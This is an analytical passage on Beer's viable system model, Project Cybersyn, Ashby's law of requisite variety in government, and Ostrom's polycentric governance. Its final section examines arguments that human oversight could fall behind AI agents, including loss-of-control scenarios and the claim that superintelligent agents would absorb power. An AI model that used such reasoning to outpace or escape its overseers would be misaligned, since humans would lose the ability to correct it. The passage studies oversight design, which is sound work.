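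Beer's solution is to reduce the larger variety, enlarge the smaller one, or do both. Reducing the variety that reaches a regulator is called attenuation. If wards report only the problems they can't solve, and at most one arises a day, the chief executive can receive 121 different messages (40 wards times three problems, plus "no problem"), or 6.9 bits. If each of the trust's four hospitals reports only "one of our wards has this problem", there are 13 possible messages, or 3.7 bits. Sixteen decisions might then be enough, as long as someone in the hospital knows which ward has the problem.

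Amplification means increasing the variety of a regulator's responses. The trust could let each ward manager borrow nurses, open spare beds, do both or do neither. Forty managers with four responses each have 80 bits of variety between them, which matches the variety of the wards' problems. The chief executive couldn't get the same result by giving orders, because the orders would have to carry 80 bits a day. Beer's case for local autonomy rests largely on this calculation.

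Extra variety helps only if it reaches the point of action. Beer noted that psychiatrists had a vast number of names for mental illnesses but only a handful of treatments, so more precise names did little to help them manage an illness. He used the example against Ashby, himself a psychiatrist, who thought of the law of requisite variety mainly as a limit on channels. He also contrasted a map reference, which can guide a detailed response, with a policy of cutting all costs by 10%, which can't because it contains nothing about any particular department.

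### Four rules for channels

Beer gives four rules, which he calls principles of organisation:

1. The varieties of managers, operations and environment tend to become equal, and designers should make this happen with the least damage to people and the least cost.
2. Each channel between them must be able to carry relevant information faster than its source generates it.
3. Wherever a message crosses a boundary, something has to translate it, and the translation must have at least as much variety as the channel.
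4. The other three rules must hold continually, without gaps or delays.

The first rule implies that the gap closes even if nobody plans for it. If a trust has too few staff for its patients, waiting lists grow and some patients give up, which reduces demand to what the staff can handle.

Translation often fails on ordinary forms. Suppose that each ward reports green for no shortage, amber for a shortage of either nurses or beds, and red for a shortage of both. The form has three colours for four situations, so an amber report doesn't show which is short. The fourth rule would forbid a weekly report on bed shortages that last a day. Beer gives no figure for how much delay is too much, but the results on control under delay show that it depends on how fast the problem grows.

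### The five systems in a hospital trust

Schwaninger and Scheef (2016) give compact definitions of the five systems in *A Test of the Viable System Model*. These systems are functions, so one person may perform several of them, or all five in a small clinic.

**System 1** is operations, the units that do the organisation's work, each with its own management. In the trust, these include the emergency department, maternity and surgery, but not payroll, which only supports that work. Each unit deals with its own patients and makes most of its own decisions.

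**System 2** coordinates the units so that they don't disrupt one another. If surgery and the emergency department both see 20 empty beds and both plan to fill them, surgery has to cancel operations. It then books fewer for the next week, and the beds stand empty again. Like a thermostat working from old readings, surgery keeps overcorrecting. A shared bed list and a timetable for the operating theatres could stop these swings without anyone giving an order.

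**System 3** controls the whole organisation day to day. It allocates money and staff, agrees targets with the units and holds them to account. What is best for the trust may be worse for one unit, as when maternity gives up beds to flu patients in winter. Beer wanted System 3 to intervene only as much as it must to hold the organisation together.

System 3 also needs an audit channel, called System 3*, because most of its information comes from the managers it is supposed to check. An auditor might visit the emergency department at night, count the people waiting and compare the count with the official figure. Schwaninger and Scheef also include informal contact in this channel, such as lunches between managers and staff.

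**System 4** monitors the outside environment and plans for the future. In the trust, it might be a planning team that studies the ageing of the local population and new drugs that could replace some operations. It competes with System 3 for resources, since money spent on nurses this winter is not available for a clinic in five years. One of Beer's axioms is that the two should have equal variety. If the finance office has sixty people and the planning team has two, the trust will probably always put current needs ahead of future ones.

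**System 5** sets policy and identity, and settles what Systems 3 and 4 can't settle between them. In the trust, this is roughly the board's job. Beer found it very hard to say who belongs in System 5, because shareholders, employees and customers have different ideas of what an organisation is for. The biggest confusion he met in his career was about the purpose of a health system.

He also describes a typical way for System 5 to fail. Its members have usually come up from System 3 and are uncomfortable without clear duties. When something goes wrong in operations, they become absorbed in it and never return to their System 5 role. A board chair who used to be a surgeon might spend every meeting on theatre timetables. Beer writes that without a working System 4, such an organisation is like a cat without a cerebrum, which reacts to prods but can't plan.

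Beer says that someone who knows the model can find about half a dozen causes for concern within a day or so. The model has five functions to check and many links between them, so an investigator could probably find that many faults in any organization. Finding them may therefore not show the model's power.

### Systems inside systems

Each unit in System 1 must itself be a viable system, with all five functions. The maternity unit has midwives' rotas for coordination, a head of midwifery for day-to-day control, and ideally someone who watches the birth rate. The trust is in turn one unit in the System 1 of a national health service. According to Beer's recursion theorem, every viable system contains, and is contained in, another viable system. He extends the series down to cells and up to the planet.

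Recursion spreads the work of regulation over several levels. If a trust has four hospitals with ten wards each, each hospital manager faces 20 bits of ward problems instead of the 80 from all forty wards, and the trust deals only with what the hospitals can't handle.

The boundaries are partly a matter of choice. The maternity unit may also belong to a medical school and to a regional network of maternity units, and each gives a different series. Beer accepts that the boundaries, and even the number five, are arbitrary, but he insists that something must perform the function of System 5.

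Autonomous units in the model are still subject to interference. When one company buys another, the buyer usually promises to respect its independence. Beer calls this "poppycock", because the links to the parent inevitably use up some of the subsidiary's variety. He adds that if the buyer did leave all of it intact, the subsidiary might well take over the buyer.

### Alarms that skip levels

Attenuation filters out routine reports, but it can also filter out an urgent one. Beer therefore adds alarms that bypass the ordinary reporting channels. He calls them algedonic, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure, because they can signal unexpected success as well as trouble.

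An alarm needs a standard of what is normal. Beer compares what a unit is achieving (actuality) with what it could achieve now with the same resources (capability) and what it could achieve with development (potentiality). For example, an operating theatre might do 12 operations a day but be able to do 15 with its present staff and 20 with a new recovery room.

| Ratio | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
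| Productivity | 12/15 | 0.80 |
| Latency | 15/20 | 0.75 |
| Performance | 12/20 | 0.60 |

If productivity moves further than chance would explain, the theatre's manager gets an alert. If the manager doesn't correct the problem within a set time, the alert goes to the hospital, and then to the trust.

The thresholds matter a great deal. If software checks ten figures a day for each of 40 wards, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will raise about four false alarms a day. The time limit should keep most of these from reaching the top, but ward managers will still have to deal with them.

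### Project Cybersyn

The largest application of the model was in Chile. Salvador Allende, a socialist, became president in 1970 and began to nationalise industry. By the end of 1971, the state had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other companies. Eden Medina (2006) describes in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* how hard these firms were to manage. Fewer than a quarter of the firms taken over in the first year were on the government's list for nationalisation, partly because workers sometimes seized their factories. The government divided management posts equally among the parties in its coalition, regardless of competence.

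In July 1971, Fernando Flores, an engineer at the state development agency, wrote to Beer for advice. That November, Beer explained the model to Allende. Beer had reserved System 5 for the president, but when he reached it, Allende said, "At last, *el pueblo*" (the people).

The project, called Cybersyn, had four parts. Medina, in *Project Cybersyn*, describes how far the work had got on each.

| Part | Purpose | Progress |
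|---|---|---|
| Cybernet | Telex machines to carry data between state firms and a computer in Santiago | In use; the team found 400 unused machines in storage |
| Cyberstride | Software to spot significant changes in production figures and forecast trends | A temporary version gave its first results in March 1972; the permanent one required a study of every firm |
| CHECO | A simulator for trying out economic policies | An early version was under way in March 1972 |
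| Operations room | A place for officials to see the information and decide | A prototype, which Allende visited at the end of 1972 |

Cyberstride was an attenuator. Officials had been working from long printed reports based on monthly or yearly data, and the software would have shown them which few industries needed attention. It had to run on a single mainframe because the project could not get time on any others.

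In October 1972, a strike by thousands of truck owners threatened the supply of essential goods. The government extended the telex network beyond industry and used it to direct fuel, materials and trucks, and to learn which roads were open. Beer estimated the traffic at 2,000 messages a day. Medina concludes that the network helped the government survive.

The strike is good evidence that a fast channel can help a government in a crisis. It is much weaker evidence for the viable system model, because Medina credits the telex network and not the software or the simulator, and the operations room was not due until November. The telex machines might have worked about as well for a government that did not use Beer's model.

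Flores came to think that even a finished Cybersyn couldn't handle runaway inflation, falling copper prices, a lack of foreign credit or hoarding. In Ashby's terms, the government had too few possible responses as well as too little information, and better reports wouldn't have provided foreign credit. Beer drew the opposite conclusion and wanted to extend cybernetics to distribution and consumption.

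The military coup of 11 September 1973 ended the project. Nobody can know whether the complete system would have raised production, or whether it would have given more power to workers or to ministers. The coup doesn't refute the model, even though a viable state ought to survive, because Chile had built only part of the design and had done so while the United States was working to damage its economy.

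### Whose purposes the system serves

The philosopher Werner Ulrich argued in 1981 that the model explains how a system stays stable but gives its members no help in choosing their goals. Cybersyn, he wrote, might make workers more effective, but only as tools of production. He called it closer to "managerial fascism" than to the democratic socialism it was meant to serve. John Adams had called the model a computerised tyranny in 1973, and Peter Checkland objected in 1980 that its "autonomous" units have only as much freedom as the cohesion of the whole allows.

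Thomas (2006), in *Is the Viable System Model of organization inimical to the concept of human freedom?*, replies that freedom has at least three parts: the power to get what you choose, the range of choices open to you, and who sets that range. He thinks Ulrich ignored the range. Allende's coalition estimated that half of Chilean children under fifteen were malnourished, so higher production could have made people freer in an obvious way. Thomas answers the question of who sets the range by arguing that the model is value-free and can't be blamed for its uses, and that Allende respected democratic institutions.

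The point about production is good. Ulrich complained that the model doesn't deal with the choice of purposes, and calling the model value-free seems to concede most of his case. Allende's character doesn't settle the matter either, because governments change. Beer himself wrote that a president may embody the people, or "a gang of thugs" may overtake the presidency, as in 1973.

Beer told people who worried about free will that everyone accepts constraints when they take a job, and that anyone who finds a system oppressive should leave if they can. That answer works fairly well for a firm, but citizens usually can't leave their state.

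The systems theorist M. C. Jackson objected that the model is "unitary" and "functionalist". He argued that it treats an organisation as if its members shared a purpose, and explains each part by what it contributes to the whole, so it can't deal with political conflict. Espinosa (2025), in *Revisiting the Viable System Model as an emancipatory systems approach*, defends the model as a means of emancipation and reports that Jackson has become more supportive over the years. Swann, in *Towards an anarchist cybernetics*, applies the model to anarchist groups using the idea of a "functional hierarchy", in which the levels are kinds of decision and needn't be ranks of people.

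Events in Chile partly support Jackson's objection. In some factories, workers refused to listen to managers from other political parties, which led to rounds of party meetings and negotiations. A consultant could call this a fault in System 2 or System 5, but that would do little to settle who should run the factory. The model can help locate a conflict that is blocking an organisation, but it has no procedure for deciding who is right.

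### How well the evidence supports the model

Beer claimed that the five functions are necessary and sufficient for viability. The evidence for this is mostly case studies by people who were using the model. Beer and others applied it to steelmaking, a bakery, insurance companies, governments and even honeybee colonies. Schwaninger and Scheef knew of no published report of a failed application. Some applications have very likely failed, so the published cases are probably a biased sample.

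Schwaninger and Scheef also describe two earlier dissertations. Crisan Tran surveyed start-ups in 2006 and got mixed results, though System 4 had a significant positive influence on viability. Frost studied groups of specialists at Siemens in 2005 and found that groups with stronger versions of the functions tended to last longer.

Their own test used 261 questionnaires from managers and owners at a business congress in Austria. Respondents reported how well developed each system was in their company or division. The survey couldn't measure survival directly, so it used organisational culture as a proxy, which respondents rated on scales such as open to closed, adaptive to unadaptive, and modest to arrogant.

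Systems 1, 2, 4 and 5 were each associated with a healthier culture, but System 3 had a slightly negative coefficient overall (−0.06) and a clearly negative one among firms with fewer than 50 people (−0.19). Uneven development of the five systems made no significant difference, which fits poorly with the theory's heavy reliance on balance.

Schwaninger and Scheef suggest that modern firms handle central control through teams and networks, which their questions failed to capture. Their conclusion that the study strongly corroborates the model seems too generous. The same person rated both the management and the culture, so an enthusiastic manager would rate both highly. Three measures of past financial performance gave inconclusive results. Most of the organisations had no system that scored above 3 on a five-point scale, yet all were still operating. Either the scale was too strict or an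 organisation can survive for some time with weak versions of functions that Beer thought necessary.

Pfiffner (2017), in *System viability of organizations and the aetiology of organizational crisis*, used an outcome closer to Beer's claim. He assessed 135 institutions by questionnaire and found a strong connection between failing to meet the model's conditions and being in an existential crisis. This is probably the best evidence for the model so far. But the crisis could also cause the failure to meet the conditions, because an organisation that is running out of money may stop planning and coordinating.

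These studies make it plausible that organisations with weak coordination, planning or policy do worse, but many theories of management would predict the same. The evidence doesn't show that the five functions are sufficient, or that Beer's division is better than others.

### Uses for artificial intelligence

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply the model to AI. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) uses recursion to suggest that very capable AI might arrive as a system of systems, with models inside agents, agents inside platforms, and platforms inside institutions and their regulators. The argument is conceptual. *Serendipity with Generative AI* (2026) also uses the model as its theoretical framework, matching each of the five systems to a role in using generative AI to find new uses for existing knowledge.

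*Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio* (2025) proposes AI agents that would work in a computer game about building factories. It uses Beer's model as supporting theory, with Systems 3 and 4 describing the conflict between efficiency and flexibility and System 5 as arbiter. It suggests that AI could improve efficiency and flexibility at once.

*Reducing research bureaucracy in UK higher education* (2025) reports an experiment in which generative AI judged the quality of research. It interprets the AI as extra capacity for System 3, with people still responsible for coordination and policy. The experiment tested the AI's judgments, but not whether universities work better when they have all five functions.

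AI agents could provide a cleaner test of the model than firms have. A researcher could run a group of agents on a long task many times, then repeat the runs without a coordinator, an auditor or a planner. If Beer is right, removing any of the five functions should eventually make the group fail, though the task would have to change enough during the run for planning to matter.

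## Governments and other institutions as regulators

Ashby applied the law of requisite variety unchanged to whole societies. An ecologist who lacks the capacity to control everything might deal with viral infections and leave bacterial ones alone, and an economist faces the same sort of choice. Ashby's claim that Hitler's control over Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power" holds only if the regulator excludes the officials and police who carried out his orders.

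### A dictator and the officials

The general in Ashby's exercise could dictate 360,000 bits of orders a day. A dictator who did the same in a country of 60 million people would have 0.006 bits a day for each person, enough for one yes-or-no decision about each of them every five or six months. "1 man-power" seems about right as a limit on what one person can decide case by case.

But a dictator can also issue standing rules, like the three that let the water bath cope with a year of disturbances. Suppose a decree contains one rule for each of three kinds of case, and 10,000 officials each apply it to one case a day. If the three kinds are equally common and the cases are independent, the officials' responses have an entropy of about 15,850 bits a day. All of that entropy can be used to offset disturbances, so the regime can regulate far more than its leader could alone.

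The dictator's own capacity limits how many rules they can write, how quickly they can revise them and how well they can check that officials follow them. A dictator who reads 20 inspection reports a day would need 500 days to read one on each of 10,000 officials. In the meantime, officials can bend the rules for their own purposes, which gives them some of the regime's control. Ashby's figure is a limit on personal control, but not on what a government can do to a population.

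### Hierarchies

In *Complexity rising*, Bar-Yam (2002) made a more careful version of the argument that takes subordinates into account. It concerns an idealised hierarchy in which people coordinate only through their superiors.

1. If one department's actions must fit with another's, the information has to pass through someone above both of them.
2. That person's behaviour must therefore reflect every effect that the two departments have on each other.
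3. For effects between the largest parts of the organisation, that person is the one at the top.
4. So the coordinated behaviour of the whole organisation can't be more complex than the behaviour of the person at the top.

A hierarchy therefore enlarges the scale of one person's behaviour but not its variety. A commander can move 5,000 soldiers as easily as one, but if they all have to move together, they have no more possible destinations than the commander can choose between. The soldiers may do many different things individually, but they can't coordinate those actions across the whole army without the commander.

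Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2019), in *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications*, apply the limit to the group at the top as well as to a single leader, but only for decisions about the behaviour of the entire organisation. They add that choosing the right responses can be much harder than having them available. If a government has ten responses for ten situations, there are 3,628,800 ways to pair them. Finding the right pairing takes about 21.8 bits of information, while picking one response takes only 3.3.

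Bar-Yam uses the limit to explain how organisations have changed over history. In ancient empires, one overseer could direct many people because they all did the same simple task. As work became more varied, each manager could direct fewer people, so organisations added layers of managers, who condensed reports going up and added detail to orders going down. Once the joint task became too complex for any one person, extra layers no longer helped, and people had to coordinate directly with one another. He thinks this is why many dictatorships, communist economies and corporate hierarchies gave way to less centralised systems in the late twentieth century.

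Bar-Yam's argument is weak as history because he didn't measure the complexity of any of these countries, and debt, war and popular opposition also bring down governments. His own example of food supply suggests that central control can survive even when the task is too complex for it. A city may have thousands of shops and restaurants, each with its own needs. A central planner could manage only by cutting the choice to a few products in a few shops, which he notes communist food supply was known for. Governments kept up this attenuation for decades, although it served customers poorly.

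Bar-Yam also accepts that his conclusion doesn't hold for real organisations with sideways links between departments, such as the shared bed list in Beer's design. His argument is therefore best read as a reason for a government to allow such links, but it gives no estimate of how complex a task must be before they are needed.

### Matching at every scale

A government can have plenty of variety in its local offices and still be unable to act as a whole. Ashby's law doesn't account for this because it compares only the regulator's total variety with that of the system it regulates. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, extend the law to cover the scale of an action, meaning the number of parts that act together.

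The formal model pairs each part of the system with a part of its environment. In a country with several regions, x₁ could be the policy in region 1 and y₁ the local conditions that call for different policies there. Conditions that call for the same policy count as one. The government matches its environment if H(yᵢ|xᵢ) = 0 for every region, meaning no region has the same policy under two conditions that need different ones.

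They then calculate a complexity profile, C(n), which gives a number of bits for each scale n.

1. C(1) is the entropy of all the parts taken together.
2. For C(2), split the parts into two groups. C(2) is the mutual information between the groups.
3. For each larger n, split one of the existing groups in two. C(n) is the mutual information between the two new groups.

Under the multi-scale law of requisite variety, a system that matches its environment has a complexity C(n) at least as large as the environment's at every scale n. This holds however the parts are split, as long as the system and the environment are split in the same way.

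Their examples are education and trade. Towns may need different schools, so a single national education policy would fit some of them badly. Trade policy has the opposite problem, because it would be ineffective for each city to set its own. With two regions and two equally likely policies in each, the profiles are:

| | C(1) | C(2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two regions vary independently | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
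| The two regions always do the same | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |

If the regions' educational needs are independent, the environment has the profile in the first row. A national policy has the profile in the second row, and it fails at scale 1 because it has 1 bit and needs 2.

For trade, suppose both regions always need the same policy, which gives the environment the profile in the second row. Regions that set their policies independently have 2 bits in total, more than the environment's 1 bit, so they pass Ashby's test. They fail at scale 2, where they have 0 bits and need 1.

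The totals are equal because of a sum rule that Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam prove for all such profiles. The figures for all scales add up to the sum of the parts' separate entropies, so coordination at a large scale reduces variety at a small one. One of their examples is a hierarchy of seven people, with a leader, two deputies and four juniors. Suppose each person makes three yes-or-no decisions, with both answers equally likely.

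| | C(1) | C(2) to C(7), each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone copies the leader | 3 bits | 3 bits | 21 bits |
| Everyone copies one decision and makes two alone | 15 bits | 1 bit | 21 bits |
| Everyone decides alone | 21 bits | 0 bits | 21 bits |

The trade-off is less strict for a government than the table suggests. It applies to a fixed set of people with fixed options, and a government can hire more people. A government can also run trade policy centrally and leave schools to the towns, since each policy area has its own profile. A profile describes what the parts do but not what causes them to do it. Two unconnected thermostats in rooms that always get cold together have the same profile as two connected ones.

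A system with enough variety at each scale can still fail if its parts are divided in the wrong way. In an example from Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's earlier paper, four people who can each lift 100 pounds have to move two 200-pound couches, and each person can coordinate with only one friend. Both couches move if friends lift together, but neither moves if each couch gets one person from each pair. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam suspect that the division of the United States into states has a similar fault, because cities in different states often have more in common with each other than with the countryside around them.

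They also offer the eurozone as a possible mismatch. Its countries share one monetary policy but mostly set their own taxes and spending. If one country is in a boom and another is in a slump, they need different interest rates but can't have them. The mismatch is the same kind as in the education case, but it is only part of the argument about the euro, because a shared currency also makes trade between members easier, a benefit the profile doesn't include.

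### Overlapping authorities

Many conversations with Ashby at a research centre at Stanford in 1955–56 convinced the political scientist Vincent Ostrom that a system of government must be at least as complex as whatever it governs. He and Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, used the idea to defend polycentric government, in which citizens set up several authorities at different scales, each with some independence.

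In *Polycentricity, Complexity, and the Commons*, Elinor Ostrom considers how people might manage a shared resource such as a forest or a fishery. Field studies had found 27 types of rule about who may use such a resource and over 100 types about what users may take and how. If each of the 27 is either in force or not, they alone allow about 134 million combinations. Nobody can work out the best combination in advance, so she treats every change of rules as an experiment that may fail.

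When a single authority changes a rule, it experiments on the whole region at once. Suppose one rule change in ten fails. With one authority, the whole coast fails one time in ten. With three independent authorities, all three fail together only one time in 1,000. (Ostrom mistakenly gives 1 in 100.) The average amount of failure is the same, but the chance that at least one stretch of coast fails rises to 27%. Separate authorities therefore help most when a local failure is recoverable and a general one isn't. The calculation assumes that the authorities don't all copy the same bad idea and that one fishery's collapse doesn't damage the next.

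One of her main examples is the Maine lobster fishery in the 1990s. To fish there, people had to join a "harbour gang", the group that worked from a particular harbour, and could set traps only in its territory. The gangs had different rules along the coast, and they usually dealt with intruders by secretly destroying their gear. The state made the rules that applied everywhere, such as minimum and maximum sizes and a ban on catching lobsters with eggs. It didn't limit the number of fishers, because the gangs already did.

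Each level also made up for some weaknesses of the other. When stocks were very low in the late 1920s and many harbours were not enforcing the rules, the state threatened to close the fishery, and by the late 1930s the stocks had recovered. When the gang system later began to break down, the state created zones with elected councils, which could limit traps and fishing days. The councils then set up an informal joint council for problems that crossed zones. Only about six patrol officers on the water policed 6,800 lobster fishers and all the other fisheries, and they also enforced the coastal environmental laws.

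This fits the multi-scale law well. Trap limits can differ between harbours, but a gang that spared egg-bearing lobsters would gain little if its neighbours caught them. The fishery is also good evidence that overlapping authorities can work. Ostrom cites a statistical study that found the territories helped to conserve the lobsters. But she chose the fishery as an example of success, and lobster numbers also depend on things no council controls, such as water temperature.

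The case gives weaker support to the version of Ashby's law that Ostrom used, in which a system of governance needs as much variety in its actions as the ecosystem it regulates has. The gangs had no separate response for each thing that could happen to a lobster population. They limited the number of fishers, and the lobsters' reproduction absorbed much of the remaining disturbance. In Ashby's terms, the fishery had a lot of buffering, and the rules protected that buffering.

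Managing salmon in Washington State required more coordination because the fish pass through many groups' fishing areas. After a court decision in the mid-1970s, the state had to manage them jointly with 21 Indian tribes. Ostrom writes that the state's involvement makes it "safe" for a local group to conserve fish, since the group knows others are doing the same. The tribes look after particular stocks, whereas the earlier central system managed groups of species and spent little time on the rivers where salmon breed.

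Ostrom acknowledges that local control can fail. Some groups never organise, some choose bad rules, and some become "local tyrannies" run by a leader or an elite for its own benefit, especially where people can't easily leave. She relies on larger governments to protect people's rights in these cases. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009), cites large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world to challenge the presumption that governments always do better than resource users. The studies are compatible with governments doing better in many places.

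### Disagreement about outcomes

Ashby's theory takes the acceptable outcomes as given. In a society, people disagree about which outcomes are acceptable, and this disagreement changes how much variety a regulator needs.

Suppose a town council deals with 16 distinguishable traffic problems (4 bits). With no buffering, there are at least 16 possible results. Shopkeepers would accept only two of them, a and b, and residents would accept only b and c. To satisfy either group alone, the council needs at least eight responses (3 bits), because each group accepts two results. To satisfy both, it can allow only b, so it needs at least 16. If the residents would accept only c, no number of responses could satisfy both groups.

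A council may therefore need more options to satisfy every group than to satisfy one, which gives a council with few options a reason to ignore some groups. The law of requisite variety still holds for each group's list of acceptable results. But the claim that a council "lacks requisite variety" has to specify the list, because it may be true for the residents' list and false for the shopkeepers'.

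### Who regulates whom

Ashby knew that in a very large system, people can draw the line between the source of disturbances and their environment in several ways, and he thought the choice usually wouldn't affect the conclusions much. Where they draw the line around the regulator does affect the conclusions, because moving it changes how many responses the regulator has, as the case of the dictator shows.

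People may also disagree about which party is the regulator. A tax office sees a new method of evasion as a disturbance, while a taxpayer sees an unfair tax demand as one, and sees the accountant and the courts as part of the regulator. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, points out that several controllers often act on the same thing, like the parents and teachers of one child, and may cooperate or compete. He concludes that a controller needs exclusive control over its variables as well as enough variety.

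That condition seems too strict. A council can treat other authorities' actions as further disturbances and still succeed if it has enough responses to them. The bigger difficulty is that people react to the regulator. Ashby's main hope for a regulator with limited capacity was to find regularities in the disturbances, like the three kinds of event that kept affecting the water bath. Events such as draughts don't adapt to the regulator, but a tax evader who learns that the office runs three checks can look for a method that passes all three.

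Ashby mentioned this kind of case when he noted that his table of outcomes is the same as the pay-off matrix in game theory, where several regulators may compete for different results. He called the two subjects the foundations of the theory of "How to get your Own Way", but he didn't develop the idea. The inequality still applies to such a contest, provided the analyst specifies who the regulator is and keeps to that choice throughout, but it can't be used to predict what the other players will do.

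### Uncounted variety

Few people who apply the law of requisite variety to societies have counted the possible states. Berrisford calls such applications "more art than science". A citizen who is either rich or poor, and either communist or capitalist, has four possible states, but a large business may keep thousands of kinds of record, and he considers its variety incalculable. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* similarly states that listing the components of a real social system precisely is impossible in practice.

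However, a regulator needs only the number of situations that call for different responses, not the full count. This number is also hard to estimate, and the conclusion can depend on it.

Suppose one planner supplies food to a city with 5,000 shops and restaurants. If each needs one of eight standard deliveries a day, the orders carry 15,000 bits, about 4% of what Ashby's general could dictate, so one planner could manage the city. If the planner must instead decide for each outlet whether to restock each of 1,000 products, the orders could carry up to 5 million bits, about 14 times what the general could dictate and far too much for one planner.

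Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam admit that nobody has precisely calculated the profiles in their social examples, but argue that precision isn't necessary when a rough comparison already shows a large mismatch. This is reasonable if the estimates are chosen to make a mismatch harder to find, with a low figure for what the task requires and a high one for what the regulator can do. The food example doesn't meet this condition, because the low figure gives no mismatch at all. The applications to dictatorships and the eurozone have no figures to test, so Berrisford's description of them seems fair. Narrower questions, such as whether six officers can inspect 6,800 boats in a week, are easier to answer with a count.

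### Whose goals the regulator serves

Ashby's theory applies whoever sets the regulator's target, so words such as "regulation", "disturbance" and "stability" can make one party's aims sound like everyone's. A strike is a disturbance to a ministry of transport, but the strikers see it as a response to a disturbance, perhaps a cut in pay. Werner Ulrich criticised Beer's model for helping an organisation to be stable without helping its members to choose its purposes, and the same criticism applies to Ashby's law.

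The same is true in Ostrom's fishery, where the harbour gangs kept the number of fishers down. This was good for the lobsters and for the gangs' members, but someone whose traps they destroyed might not have called it regulation. Ostrom lists unfair exclusion among the dangers of local control, and the law of requisite variety does not help decide which exclusions are unfair.

The inequality doesn't favour any party, so it can also help those being regulated. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam observe that the complexity that helps a system deal with its environment may prevent others from managing it. Vincent Ostrom found a similar idea in the American constitution, which gives each branch of government a veto over the others to reduce the number of things the government can do.

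A lack of requisite variety is therefore not always a fault to correct. A secret police force with too few officers to follow every dissident lacks requisite variety for its task, and most citizens would be safer if it stayed too small to do so.

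## The argument that institutions could fall behind automated systems

Ashby's general could not keep up with ten enemy divisions. Some people expect governments, courts and companies to end up in the same position with automated systems, which can act faster and in more ways than their supervisors can follow. The argument has four premises:

1. An outcome stays within limits only if the regulator's usable variety per unit of time covers the disturbances that buffering does not absorb.
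2. Automated systems make disturbances more varied and more frequent.
3. The capacity of institutions depends on human attention and procedure, so it grows more slowly.
4. Nothing else closes the gap.

If all four premises are true, some outcomes will escape control, but the premises don't determine which outcomes, how many or for how long. The conclusion would be true if spam became slightly worse or if a government lost the ability to run its economy.

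### Who makes the argument

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) make the boldest version of this argument in *The CASE Framework*, a scheme for governing the AI agents that companies use. They argue that the agents' variety grows combinatorially with their number, tools and freedom to act, while human cognitive variety is fixed, so unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". They think oversight can work if software sorts, summarises and escalates cases for people.

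Chin, Chiodo, Müller and Snell make a broader but milder claim in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that, on this definition, AI far below superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) can cause individuals, groups and humanity to lose some control. In their extreme scenario, AI adds more variety to the environment than any human system can handle, and people lose control of the systems they rely on even if no AI takes control.

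The claim about modest AI is easier to accept than it sounds, because the definition of loss of control is so broad. Chin and colleagues include missed trains and lost elections. They think the important question is whether people can recover from a failure.

Jeroen Janssen makes the argument most cautiously, calling the use of Ashby's law against one-off audits "an application, not an information-theoretic proof" in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*. Janssen also credits Anthony Aguirre with a related argument about civilisation as a whole and superintelligent agents. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) writes that superintelligent systems could work hundreds of times faster than people, take in far more data and form larger and more effective groups. The announcement of his later essay *Control Inversion*, in Keep the Future Human's *Executive summary*, goes further, stating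 that such agents "would absorb power, not grant it".

### Usable variety per unit of time

The first premise applies the law of requisite variety to rates. Chin and colleagues use the term temporal variety for how often and how quickly a system can sense and act. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a year has almost no temporal variety, however powerful its heater. In 2014, the Swiss air force operated only during business hours, so its jets had no effective variety at night, and Switzerland had to call on France and Italy when an incident happened outside those hours. Similarly, a company that can easily answer one freedom-of-information request may miss the legal deadline if 1,000 arrive together.

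The premise is sound but leaves out the range of acceptable outcomes. It also matters whether a case can wait. An office that can decide 500 cases a day will clear a sudden batch of 1,500 in three days. If nothing gets worse in the meantime, its capacity only has to match the average flow of cases, but if the harm is immediate, it has to match the peak.

Telukunta and colleagues require oversight to match the peak in every case, which seems too strict for mistakes that are easy to reverse. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) distinguishes reversible actions from irreversible ones. Its examples of consequential actions are sending emails to outsiders, making financial transactions, and changing live databases or software. Reviewing such actions afterwards is not enough if they can't be undone and the remaining risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is unacceptable.

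### The CASE inequalities

Telukunta and colleagues also try to state the argument mathematically. Their first formula is

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)

H(A) is the entropy of the agents' behaviour and H(O) is the variety of the oversight system. H(A|O) is the uncertainty about the agents' behaviour that remains once we know what the oversight system did.

They present this as a condition that oversight must meet, but every overseer meets it, even a useless one. The right-hand side is the mutual information between A and O, and two variables can't share more information than either contains. Suppose agents behave in four equally likely ways (2 bits), and each calls for a different response.

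| Reviewer | H(O) | Uncertainty left about A | H(A) minus uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin to approve or refuse | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Gives each behaviour its own response | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In every row, H(O) is at least as large as the last figure, so all three reviewers pass. The formula would work better with a preset limit on the remaining uncertainty. If the limit is zero, H(O) must be at least 2 bits, and the first two reviewers fail. A reviewer who chose among four responses at random would still pass, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient.

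The second formula is

V(human) × G ≥ V(agents)

G is the gain a supervisor gets from tools such as automated sorting and summaries. Telukunta and colleagues recommend that companies block any deployment that fails this test, but they don't specify whether variety is a count or a number of bits. Suppose one supervisor has 16 possible responses and oversees 1,000 independent agents, each of which can be in any of four states. If variety is a count, the agents have 4^1000 joint states and the supervisor has 16 responses, so G must be about 10^601. If variety is measured in bits, the agents have 2,000 bits and the supervisor has 4, so G must be 500.

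If the CASE formula is in bits, G makes sense as a number of supervisors, because varieties in bits add up, so 500 supervisors with 4 bits each have 2,000 bits in total. That is one supervisor for every two agents, which would be expensive but mathematically possible.

Counting joint states also makes the growth look more alarming than it is, because each new agent multiplies the number of joint states by 4, while each new supervisor multiplies the number of joint responses by 16.

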